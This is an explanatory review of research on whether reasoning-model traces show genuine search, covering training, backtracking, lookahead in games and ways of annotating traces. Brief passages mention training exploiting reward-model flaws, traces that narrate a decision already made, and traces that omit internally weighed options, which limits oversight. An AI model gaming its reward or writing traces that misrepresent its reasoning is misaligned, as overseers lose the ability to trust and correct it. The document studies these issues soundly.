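# Exploration, backtracking and self-verification in the traces of reasoning models

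## What a reasoning trace is, and what would count as search in it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words, and much of it reads like search, with an approach, a dead end, another approach, and a second look at the result. But language models learn from human writing, in which people often change their minds, so a model could produce text that sounds like search without doing any.

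The difference matters for AI safety because a system that searches widely over plans optimises harder than one that imitates, and may find a way to meet its objective that nobody demonstrated and no overseer expected. It also affects how much an overseer can learn from a trace, since the trace will not show options that the model evaluates outside it.

### How a model comes to write one

A language model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The same loop produces both the trace and the answer; in DeepSeek's models, one marker opens the trace and another closes it. Because the draw is random, the same question gives a different trace on each attempt. The loop only appends text, so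 a model can't delete a bad line. Backtracking in a trace therefore means writing more text that resumes from an earlier point, while the abandoned lines remain.

The habit of writing at length comes largely from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers start from a base model, which has only had its pretraining on large amounts of text. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training update makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. One complete sampled attempt, trace and answer together, is a rollout. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the arithmetic in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces 16 rollouts, and each rollout gets an "advantage":

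advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. That number applies to the whole rollout, so in this example a useful check and a pointless one are reinforced equally if both occur in rollouts with right answers. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero, the first model it trained this way, for putting the trace between its markers, but did not score the content of the trace. It avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had found that large-scale training tends to exploit their flaws.

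OpenAI's o1 had shown in 2024 what reasoning models could do, but OpenAI released neither its traces nor its training recipe, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first highly capable model whose traces anyone could read. DeepSeek also trained a related model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 first learned to imitate thousands of example traces in a conversational style, then went through reinforcement learning and further rounds of both. According to Marjanović and colleagues, those examples included R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. R1's chatty first-person voice is therefore partly the result of editing, and its tone alone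 is poor evidence of anything. R1's training, unlike R1-Zero's, also scored the trace itself. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for the share of words in the target language and a learned safety model that judged the whole response, including the trace, but neither assessed whether the reasoning was sound.

The much-quoted "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which was trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, and then wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the report, kept the passage as a sign that reflection can emerge from a reward on final answers alone. But in the continuation that DeepSeek printed, the model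 returns to the original equation and starts by squaring both sides, as it did before.

DeepSeek also counted words. Three people drew up a list of ten reflective ones ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check"), and their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly occurred early on, turned up now and then between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Two things muddy this. Responses grew much longer over the same period, and a longer text has more room for "but". Also, at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and by its own account both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The spike in "wait" may be a new habit, or it may partly be more space. (Base models write "aha" phrases too, before any reinforcement learning.)

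### Search in the classical sense

Computer scientists had a precise notion of search long before language models, and *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) restates it in a form that fits text. A *state* records the solver's current position in the problem. Moves lead from one state to another, and the states reachable from the start form a tree with the starting state at its root. A goal check tests whether a state is a solution, while a heuristic estimates how far a state is from one. A rule determines which state to work on next. The solver may also prune states that look hopeless, which means discarding them, or backtrack to an earlier state and take a different move from there.

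Search methods differ in how they choose which state to examine next. Depth-first search follows one path until it finds a solution, returning to the last fork whenever it reaches a dead end. Breadth-first search examines every state one move from the root, then every state two moves away, and so on. It finds a shortest solution but has to keep all the open states in memory. In a trace, "breadth" means the number of different alternatives at a choice point, and "depth" means the number of successive steps along one of them.

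The number puzzle Countdown makes this concrete, which is why researchers use it often. The player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) requires the player to use every number exactly once, while *LLM-First Search* (2025) allows each number to be used at most once. The difference matters in a small example from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), where the player must make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. 2 × 5 would be a solution if numbers could be left out, but this example requires the player to use all three.

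The root of the tree is {2, 3, 5}. Moves may produce only whole numbers, and subtraction always takes the smaller number from the larger. The nine possible first moves are the sum, difference and product of each of the three pairs, since no pair divides evenly. Each first move leaves two numbers, which can be combined in three or four ways, so the tree has 32 leaves. Three of the leaves are 10, and all three come from adding 2, 3 and 5 in different orders.

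The depth-first solver in the paper starts with 2 × 5 = 10. Adding or subtracting the 3 gives 13 or 7, both wrong, so the solver goes back to the root and tries 2 × 3 = 6. Adding or subtracting the 5 gives 11 or 1, so it goes back to the root again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and finds 5 + 5 = 10. A breadth-first solver would have written out all nine first moves before combining any of their results with the remaining number.

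Such a tree grows quickly as numbers are added. With four numbers, there are 6 × 3 × 1 ways to pick the successive pairs and four operations at each of three steps, so there are 18 × 64 = 1,152 paths, the figure that *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* gives. By the same count, six numbers yield about 2.8 million. Gandhi and colleagues stopped at four because a written-out search over five could run to 60,000 tokens.

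### Four tests for a trace

In the manner of a reasoning model, the depth-first search above might read as follows. (The wording is made up; the moves are the solver's.)

> Make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each once. 2 × 5 = 10. Wait, that leaves the 3 over. 10 + 3 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7, so no. Try 2 × 3 = 6. With the 5 that gives 11 or 1. No. What about 2 + 3 = 5? Then 5 + 5 = 10. Let me check: 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, and all three numbers are in. The answer is 2 + 3 + 5.

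Is this search? The classical definition suggests four things to look for.

To count as search, a trace has to contain distinct alternatives. This one has three, the openings 2 × 5, 2 × 3 and 2 + 3. If the text had gone on to try 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 + 2 = 10, that would have been a new branch of the tree but hardly a new idea, so someone has to decide which alternatives are distinct.

Search also requires evaluating the alternatives. A trace that mentions products, sums and differences and then just uses sums lists options without evaluating them. In the Countdown trace, every first step leads to a number that the text compares with 10.

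The evaluation must also change what follows. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make this the defining feature of search, with both the choice of the next step and the decision about when to stop depending on the intermediate states. A model that always wrote two failed attempts and then a success, whatever the numbers, would meet the earlier requirements but would not be searching. Our trace is at least consistent with this requirement, since it leaves a branch after a miss and stops after a hit.

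Finally, the trace should consider the options that matter. Our trace tries three of the nine possible first moves and reaches five of the 32 leaves. It never combines 3 with 5. That does no harm when the target is 10, but if the target were 16, the only solution would be (3 + 5) × 2, which can't be reached from any of the three first moves. Traces meet this criterion to different degrees, and they don't have to be exhaustive to meet it. A solver who sees immediately that the three numbers add up to 10 needs one line and no search, and is no worse for it. Checking this criterion also requires knowing the tree independently of the trace, which is easy in Countdown and often impossible for a proof.

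The requirement that evaluation change what follows is the hardest to check. A reader can see that the text moves on after the numbers 13 and 7, but not whether it moves on because of them.

### Three readings of the same text

The simplest interpretation is that the search happens in the text. The network would do small steps, the written lines would carry the results forward, and without the line about 13 and 7 the model would have no grounds for abandoning 2 × 5. Nwadike and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something like this. One pass through a transformer, the standard design of language models, goes through a fixed number of layers, but a search may need any number of steps, depending on the input. Writing gets around this limit because each token the model writes starts another pass that can build on the last. In an idealised setting, a transformer that may write t tokens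 can reproduce any computation of t steps on a Turing machine, the textbook model of a general computer. This is a reason to think that hard problems need *some* intermediate text, but it doesn't show that the model uses the text in the way its meaning suggests.

Gandhi and colleagues showed that search in text is possible. They trained a small transformer (250 million parameters) from scratch on 500,000 written-out Countdown searches, including the dead ends. Twelve depth-first and breadth-first strategies produced these searches, and only about 57% reached the target. They trained a second model of the same size only on optimal solutions, one for each of the 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems, and the model trained on optimal solutions solved 25.73%. The first model worked out each new state itself, without an outside program,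 and made about two arithmetic errors per search. But it was trained only on Countdown searches, and a general reasoning model might write similar lines for other reasons.

The search might instead happen inside the network, with only part of it appearing in the text. A model could consider several first steps before it writes one, and drop some without ever mentioning them. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models (2026)* gives an example with no intermediate text, using HUGINN-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers in a loop before it produces a token. Its training makes it possible to read off, after each pass through the loop, the answer it would give if it stopped there. Probability was first spread over several answers, then concentrated on one, and in 32% of cases later shifted to another. Those reversals improved accuracy by 34%, and the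 abandoned answer was mostly the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Most language models don't loop like this, so for R1 or Qwen the result shows only what a network can do in principle.

Alternatively, the model may have already settled on its answer, so that the trace only looks like deliberation. Researchers call this performative reasoning. The Countdown trace could be an example. Adding 2, 3 and 5 is so easy that a single pass may well be enough. If so, the detours through 2 × 5 and 2 × 3 didn't help find the answer, but the text of the trace would be the same.

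Telling these interpretations apart requires experiments as well as reading the trace. Experimenters can alter or delete a line and see whether the answer changes, as it should if the search happens in the text. They can also look for the final answer inside the network while the trace still contains other options. An answer that is present from the first token and never changes suggests narration. Internal search is more likely if several candidates strengthen and weaken inside the network without appearing in the text. The same model could also do different things on different problems, narrating its way through 2 + 3 + 5 but needing every written line for a puzzle with six numbers.

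### Ways of marking up a trace

Before anyone can count backtracks or alternatives, somebody has to label them, and results depend on how.

The simplest method is to count keywords from a list, such as DeepSeek's ten words. Marjanović and colleagues found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where R1 reconsiders. In the Countdown trace, DeepSeek's list matches two words, "wait" and "check". The "wait" marks a real correction, since 2 × 5 = 10 was a candidate answer (one at which the model could have stopped) that broke the rules. The "check" only repeats a sum that was already right. The list misses the actual backtracking, the two returns to the root, because they begin with "Try" and "What about". A trace can also contain a lot of search language without being better for it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models,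 mainly from the Qwen3 family, to imitate long traces, and used rule-based cues to track backtracking, checking and strategy switching. Early in training, the models wrote very long responses that kept going down unproductive paths. Later they wrote less, explored less and scored higher. Weaker models tended to pick up the length without the benefit.

A second language model can judge which sentences in a trace backtrack. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) split traces into sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify the ones that backtrack, given all the preceding text. They checked its labels manually. A competent judge would catch "Try 2 × 3 = 6" and "What about 2 + 3 = 5?", but whether it would also count "Wait, that leaves the 3 over" depends on its instructions. Roytburg and colleagues count changes of strategy and reversals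 together, while others separate switching to a new method from repairing a single step, so their totals will differ. Because the judge sees only the text, it cannot tell whether the model dropped a branch because of its evaluation of that branch or whether the branch was never a real candidate.

Other researchers rebuild the whole trace as a diagram. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these efforts. Some researchers have a language model transcribe the trace into a tree, while others group similar steps into the nodes of a graph and look for loops. As a tree, the Countdown trace has a root, three branches and five leaves, so its breadth and depth are easy to measure. The closing check has no natural place in the tree because it revisits a result already there. A graph can show that revisit as a loop, but grouping by similarity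 risks merging different branches, such as "2 × 3 = 6" and "2 + 3 = 5", because they look nearly alike. Neither diagram includes the six openings that the trace never mentions unless the annotator lays it over the full tree of the problem, which is possible for puzzles and board games such as four-in-a-row but not for most real questions.

Coarser schemes label stretches of text. Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's traces into a statement of the problem, a first breakdown with an interim answer, repeated "reconstruction" cycles, and a final decision. Many of the later cycles repeat reasoning already in the trace, which they call rumination. The scheme would label everything in our trace between "Wait" and the answer as reconstruction, so distinguishing a new opening from a repeated sum would require finer labels.

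Another way to avoid the problem is to build the labels into the task, so that nobody has to guess where backtracking occurs. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses ChainSearch, a six-number version of Countdown in which a special token, BACK, marks every point where the search abandons a branch and restores an earlier state. However, the model learned this notation from millions of artificial searches, so findings about it may not apply to a model that learned to write "hmm, wait" while solving an algebra problem.

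All of these methods need the full text of the trace, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison of twelve models because the companies' interfaces return only summaries of the traces. A summary of our example might read "tried some products, then found that the numbers add up to 10", which is accurate but can't be used to count anything. Nearly everything researchers know about traces therefore comes from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In a preliminary comparison on mathematics, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1 but gpt-oss reasons quite differently, so we shouldn't assume that a closed model's hidden trace looks like R1's.

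### Breadth across attempts

A model can also try different things in separate attempts, and no annotation of a single trace will pick that up. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

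pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, ten attempts include at least one success about 40% of the time, and a hundred do about 99.4% of the time. If p = 0, more attempts don't help. The average of pass@k over a set of problems is the model's coverage of that set. Identifying a correct attempt among the k still requires a verifier, such as a program, a proof checker or another model.

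Models with the same average success rate on single attempts can perform very differently when given several attempts. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's coverage rises to 99.9%, while the second model's stays at 50%.

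## How many alternatives a trace considers, and how far ahead it looks

Breadth and depth within a single trace are easiest to measure when every option has a name. In a board game, each move is a coordinate and a planned line of play is a list of coordinates. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a grid with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. Models have probably seen far less of this game in training than of chess, so they can rely less on memory. Psychologists had also studied how people plan in it.

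Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models, in which every pair played four games. The closed models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 entrants with complete traces. These include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, several Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-120b, which entered twice, at medium and high reasoning effort. A few of the 14, such as Llama 3.3, are ordinary chat models. The 14 entrants produced 9,696 traces, and GPT-5 converted each one into a tree. A move that the model considers for itself is a node at depth 1, the opponent's reply is at depth 2, the model's answer to that reply is at depth 3, and so on. GPT-5 had instructions to include only moves named in the trace. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5's tree matched the person's in maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and in the number of first moves in 87.9%.

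The trees are wide and shallow. In those 140 traces the human annotator found 800 candidate first moves, 186 replies by the opponent and 164 moves beyond that. The average turn has nearly six candidates but only 1.3 replies across all of them. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves depending on the model, with a mean of 1.78. Chen and colleagues compare this with a 2023 study by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues, which found that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, and further as they gain experience.

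That comparison is rough because it uses two different measures of depth. Researchers can't observe a person's search tree directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred human depth by fitting a computational model to the moves people played. The figure for language models counts only moves in the text, and a network might look ahead without writing anything down. A person thinking aloud might also mention fewer than four moves.

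Models with larger trees won more games. gpt-oss-120b also wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium, although the extra text may also have helped it read the board correctly. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rate from breadth and depth together, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025), but depth added nothing detectable (p = 0.82). The regression could easily miss a modest benefit from depth, because it has only 14 data points, several from the same model families, and models that searched more broadly also tended to search deeper. It also compares different models, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if one of them searched deeper.

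### Do the deeper moves affect the choice?

A trace can contain a five-move plan even if the model's final decision doesn't depend on moves two to five. Chen and colleagues tested for this in two ways, first by checking which rule best predicts a model's move from its own tree.

Each rule starts from a score h(s) for a board position s, seen from the model's side. The score depends on such things as how many lines contain two or three of the model's pieces with no opposing piece in the way. The rule then passes scores up the tree to give each candidate first move a value V:

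- V(s) = h(s), if the trace looks no further than s
- V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max V(s′), if the model moves next
- V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · min V(s′), if the opponent moves next

Here s′ stands for the positions after s that appear in the trace. The minimum is there because a competent opponent picks the reply that is worst for the model. The weight on looking ahead is γ, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a candidate's value depends only on the ends of the planned lines, as in a classical game program (the "full-tree" rule). With γ = 0, it depends only on the board directly after the candidate move (the "myopic" rule). Values of γ in between give the "discount" rule. In all three, the probability of playing a candidate is proportional to e^V.

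Suppose a trace considers two first moves, A and B, and two replies to each. (The numbers are made up.)

| First move | Score right after it | Scores after the two replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 and −6 | 4 | −6 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 |

Move A looks better than move B at first, but the opponent has a reply that refutes it. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, while the full-tree rule gives it about 0.1%. Under the discount rule, A is worth 4 − 10γ and B is worth 3 − 2γ, so B becomes the better move once γ exceeds 0.125. If the model plays A in positions like this one, the myopic rule will fit its games better.

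The myopic rule did fit better for all 13 models with enough usable trees. When only one of the two rules predicted the right move, it was the myopic rule on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted human moves better than a myopic rule. The result weakened a little when Chen and colleagues replaced the board features, which came from research on people, with a more general set. γ was still zero for ten models, but it was 0.21 and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at high and medium effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Chen and colleagues call these values small, but any of them would be enough to reject move A in the example above.

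The second test was causal. For three of the models, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of a trace, returned the edited trace to the model that wrote it, and had the model name a move without further reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 had labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and the depth of every move it mentioned. Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the decision changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when Chen and colleagues also deleted some or all of the paragraphs about one candidate, which together form a branch. Each cell lists the results for the three models in the same order.

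| Deleted, besides the announced decision | From the branch of the chosen move | From the largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All but the paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing the chosen branch from the trace often changes the model's move, so the models do use what they write. But nearly all of that effect comes from the paragraphs about the first move. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write lookahead without acting on it, and they warn overseers that a long plan in a trace may not have affected the decision.

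The experiment has another possible explanation. Some of the remaining paragraphs may contain a verdict, such as "this move looks strong", that the model wrote *after* looking ahead. The lookahead would then have already influenced the verdict, and deleting it afterwards would change nothing. Ruling this out would require deleting the lookahead and letting the model rewrite everything that followed. The fitted rules are useful separate evidence because they don't depend on deletion. Both tests suggest that these models mostly choose by a quick look at each candidate, but both come from the same small game.

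Choosing a move based on shallow lookahead may even be sensible. A model has to track the imagined board in its text, and Chen and colleagues point out that this tracking may become less reliable with every imagined move. If the model is probably wrong about the position four moves ahead, it should ignore that position when choosing.

### Newer models on Go problems

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests several newer models on a harder task, life-and-death problems in Go. The player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones, and a line of play only counts if it works against the opponent's best reply, so the problems test looking ahead. Bai and colleagues gave the models 600 of these problems and turned their reasoning into trees, much as Chen and colleagues did.

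The average maximum depth ranged from 2.5 to 5.4 levels across models and settings. Each line of play in these trees ends with a verdict (win, lose or undetermined) that counts as a level, so the number of moves may be one lower. Kimi-K2.5 and the largest Qwen3-VL model reached about five levels, or roughly four moves, which is somewhat deeper than any model's average in four-in-a-row. Newer training may be the reason, or the problems may require looking further ahead. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both studies, reached 4.3 to 4.6 levels on the Go problems, slightly below those two models.

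Deeper trees were not associated with better answers here either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, solved 65% of the easy problems and 19% of those in the hardest tier tested when it had to find the first move without a list of options. Kimi-K2.5 solved 27.8% and 4.4%, with deeper trees and about twice as many nodes, although Gemini's trees come from summaries and so look smaller than they are. Bai and colleagues found that the stronger models proposed the right first move early and stayed with it, while weaker ones spread their effort over shallow checks of wrong moves.

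A "search efficiency" score sums this up, rising when the right move appears early and gets a large share of the tree. The score correlates well with accuracy, but partly because of how it is defined. A model that recognised the answer immediately would score highly without searching much.

Comparing Gemini with two game programs helps to separate recognition from search. The first program was a standard tree search with no Go knowledge, and the second was KataGo, which uses a trained network to steer its search. With 200 simulated lines or positions per problem and no list of options, the unguided program solved 5% of the easy problems and 1% of the medium ones, while KataGo solved 49% and 46%. Gemini beat KataGo on the easy problems but solved only 21% of the medium ones, whose solutions are at least twice as long. This pattern would make sense if Gemini were good at picking out promising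 moves but had trouble working out the sequences that follow.

A stronger model does not necessarily write a bigger tree. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares frontier models on mathematics problems and finds that OpenAI's Astra writes the most compact trees.

### Why patchy search fails on deep problems

If models follow up only some of the options, short problems may hide the weakness. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, make this argument with a simple formula. They call a search systematic if it meets three conditions:

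- Validity: every step is a legal move from the state before it.
- Effectiveness: the search reaches at least one solution.
- Necessity: every state either helps to reach a solution or helps to rule out a dead end.

A search that breaks any of these is "wandering". The definition is strict enough to include a search that made no mistakes but ran out of time before finding a solution. On a literal reading, it might also include the Countdown trace in the previous section, because the trace's closing check goes back to a result it already had.

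The formula concerns a tree in which every choice has two branches and m of the leaves are solutions. At each risky choice, the solver overlooks the branch it needs with some fixed probability and keeps it with probability q. It has all the time it wants. For a tree of depth d, Lu and colleagues give the chance of finding at least one solution as

success = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With a single solution, the success rate is q^(d − 1), where q is the chance of keeping the needed branch at each risky choice and a tree of depth d has d − 1 such choices. A systematic search would always succeed, but a search with a 10% chance of missing the needed branch at each risky choice succeeds 0.9^5 = 59% of the time in a tree of depth 6 and 0.9^20 = 12% of the time in a tree of depth 21.

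When a problem has several solutions, the success rate declines later, so testing only on short problems can miss the decline. With ten solutions, the same solver succeeds 99.99% of the time over 5 choices, 73% over 20 and 5% over 50.

Two of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. It treats the paths to the ten solutions as independent, but they share branches near the root, where a single mistake can lose several solutions. More importantly, it assumes that the solver skips branches at random. A solver with good judgement mostly skips branches that don't matter, so it loses little. On a deep problem it has to skip some, because a tree of depth 21 has about two million leaves, too many for any trace to list. KataGo also succeeds by leaving most of the tree unexplored.

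Lu and colleagues also collected examples of errors in traces. They gave models eight tasks with known procedures, such as sorting points into clusters, and told them to write their steps in a fixed notation that a program could check. Some traces left the legal search space, for example by using a number twice in the Game of 24, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. Others skipped a region that might have contained solutions, returned to the wrong state after a dead end, or got stuck in a loop. In one Game of 24 trace, the model alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times, until its token budget ran out.

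Models also made mistakes about the current state, such as doing arithmetic wrongly or putting a point into a new cluster after merging it into another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many expressions in a Game of 24 but recalled only a few when the prompt asked it to summarise them all. Lu and colleagues blame much of this on memory. An ordinary search program keeps lists of open branches and visited states, but a language model has to work out both from a long text.

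In one test, six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the total number grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. Omissions matter more in this task than in most, since a mathematics problem usually needs just one solution. The required notation may also have made the task harder. All six models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how many orderings current models can handle before they decline.

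Training may be able to teach models the systematic search they lack. Gandhi and colleagues had already shown that a small model can learn to search from examples that include dead ends. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a framework that produces such examples automatically. A model generates continuations of a partial solution, a program checks them, and both the successes and the failures become training data for three actions: continue, finish or backtrack. According to the paper's theory, under certain assumptions, depth-first search with learned backtracking avoids the exponential losses of naive search. But the method needs a program that can recognise a failed branch, and such programs exist for puzzles and graphs but for few real-world plans.

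### New alternatives and old ones

A long trace may return to the start many times but contain few new ideas. Marjanović and colleagues annotated 400 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on four kinds of task. R1's first pass through a problem is usually its longest. Its later reconsiderations tend to get shorter, though in mathematics about every fifth one is longer. In the longer ones, R1 typically tries a new way of breaking down the problem and follows it through. In the shorter ones, it typically either ruminates or starts on an idea and drops it.

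In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people around a table so that three friends, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, sit together, with rotations counted as the same. R1 first treats the friends as a block. Six units can sit around a table in 5! = 120 ways and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, which gives 720, the right answer. R1 then tries to confirm this by fixing Pierre's seat and putting the other two on either side of him, which gives 2 × 5! = 240. This method omits the seatings in which Pierre is at the end of the group, but R1 doesn't spot the error straight away. It gets 240 again in the 13th cycle, abandons a formula in the 18th and arrives at 480 in the 20th. Marjanović and colleagues mark only one original breakdown of the problem and two changes to it, so counting each "alternatively" as an alternative would badly overestimate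 the breadth of this search.

Marjanović and colleagues also measured repetition as the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once in a trace. This share was higher for harder mathematics problems, and the vocabulary was less varied. But harder problems usually produce longer traces, and longer texts repeat more phrases, so length may explain some of the increase.

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates new alternatives from old ones by recording a tree of partial solutions and the order in which the trace visits them. Each move from one node to another is a calculation, a check or a backtrack. A check returns to an existing node, so repeated checks add nothing to the tree. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the tree and the order of visits from each trace. Its output came close to trees of known shape on the Game of 24, and human reviewers accepted about 80% of its output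 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

One of their measures is the "jump distance", the average number of tree edges between one attempted solution and the next. In the Countdown trace, the attempts give 13, 7, 11, 1 and 10. Going from 13 to 7 takes two edges, one up to 2 × 5 and one back down. Going from 7 to 11 takes four, because the path runs through the root. The remaining distances are two and four, so the average is 3. A trace that only varied its last step would score 2, regardless of its length.

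Zeng and colleagues compared five reasoning models, all of which tried far more solutions on the Game of 24 than on MATH-500, where most problems allow only one or two approaches. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta were about equally accurate, but R1 tried more solutions, which differed more from one another, while Grok tried fewer and had a higher success rate. All five models sometimes worked out a solution they had already tried as if it were new.

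One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. On the Game of 24, each solution a reasoning model tried was about as likely to be right as one from its ordinary counterpart. The reasoning models scored higher because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, before answering. This is fairly direct evidence that exploring more alternatives within a trace helps, at least on a puzzle where a wrong attempt is easy to recognise.

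Comparisons within one model are consistent with this. Zeng and colleagues generated three traces for each Game of 24 problem with QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, then kept the trace with the greatest jump distance without checking whether its answer was correct. Accuracy was 82% for QwQ and 84% for Phi-4, compared with 76% and 77% for a majority vote among the three. Majority voting may be a weak baseline here, because correct solutions can take different forms and split the vote.

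More breadth isn't better on every task. When Zeng and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, jump distance rose in the model trained on the Game of 24 and fell in the one trained on MATH-500, and both became more accurate.

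## Dropping a line of work and switching strategy

A model that considers several alternatives in one trace has to leave some of them, and researchers use the word "backtracking" for quite different ways of doing so. Suppose a model has to solve x² − 5x − 24 = 0. (The wording of these examples is made up.)

- It might repair a step: "8 × 3 = 21. No, 24." The line of work then carries on with the corrected number.
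- It might return to an earlier state: "Try (x − 6)(x + 4). That gives −2x in the middle, so no. Back to the factors of 24: (x − 8)(x + 3)." The model gives up a branch, but it is still factoring.
- It might change its method: "Guessing factors is slow. Use the quadratic formula instead."

Only a change of method is a strategy switch. By these labels, R1-Zero's "aha moment" was only a return to an earlier state.

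Studies separate these events differently, so their counts can differ widely. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched for corrective phrases such as "Let me recalculate" and found about 24 per trace in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) required both a cue such as "wait" and a real revision of what came before, and found such a "shift" in only 6.31% of traces. Their traces were also much shorter. Their category still mixes all three events, because it includes both correcting an earlier claim and adopting a new method.

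### Rare shifts and low accuracy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro wanted to know whether moments like R1-Zero's improve answers. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics. They also trained the smallest model on cryptic crosswords and on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. At regular checkpoints during training, each model made eight attempts at every test problem, at each of four settings for how random its sampling was. GPT-4o then looked for shifts in more than a million traces.

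Their formal definition of an "aha" event applies to one problem at one checkpoint and has three parts:

- Prior failure: at every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the problem was below a low threshold.
- Prior stability: at every earlier checkpoint, shifts on that problem were rare.
- Performance gain: at the current checkpoint, attempts with a shift succeed more often than attempts overall, by more than a set margin.

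Only 1.79% of samples met this definition, partly because it excludes any problem the model could already solve fairly often. If a model had been correcting itself by reconsidering since the start of training, those corrections would never count.

Shifts in the looser sense were associated with lower accuracy. The smallest model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. But the mix of tasks explains much of this gap. The paper's shift rates and sample sizes imply that about five in six of these shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The pooled figures would therefore show a large gap even if shifts had no effect.

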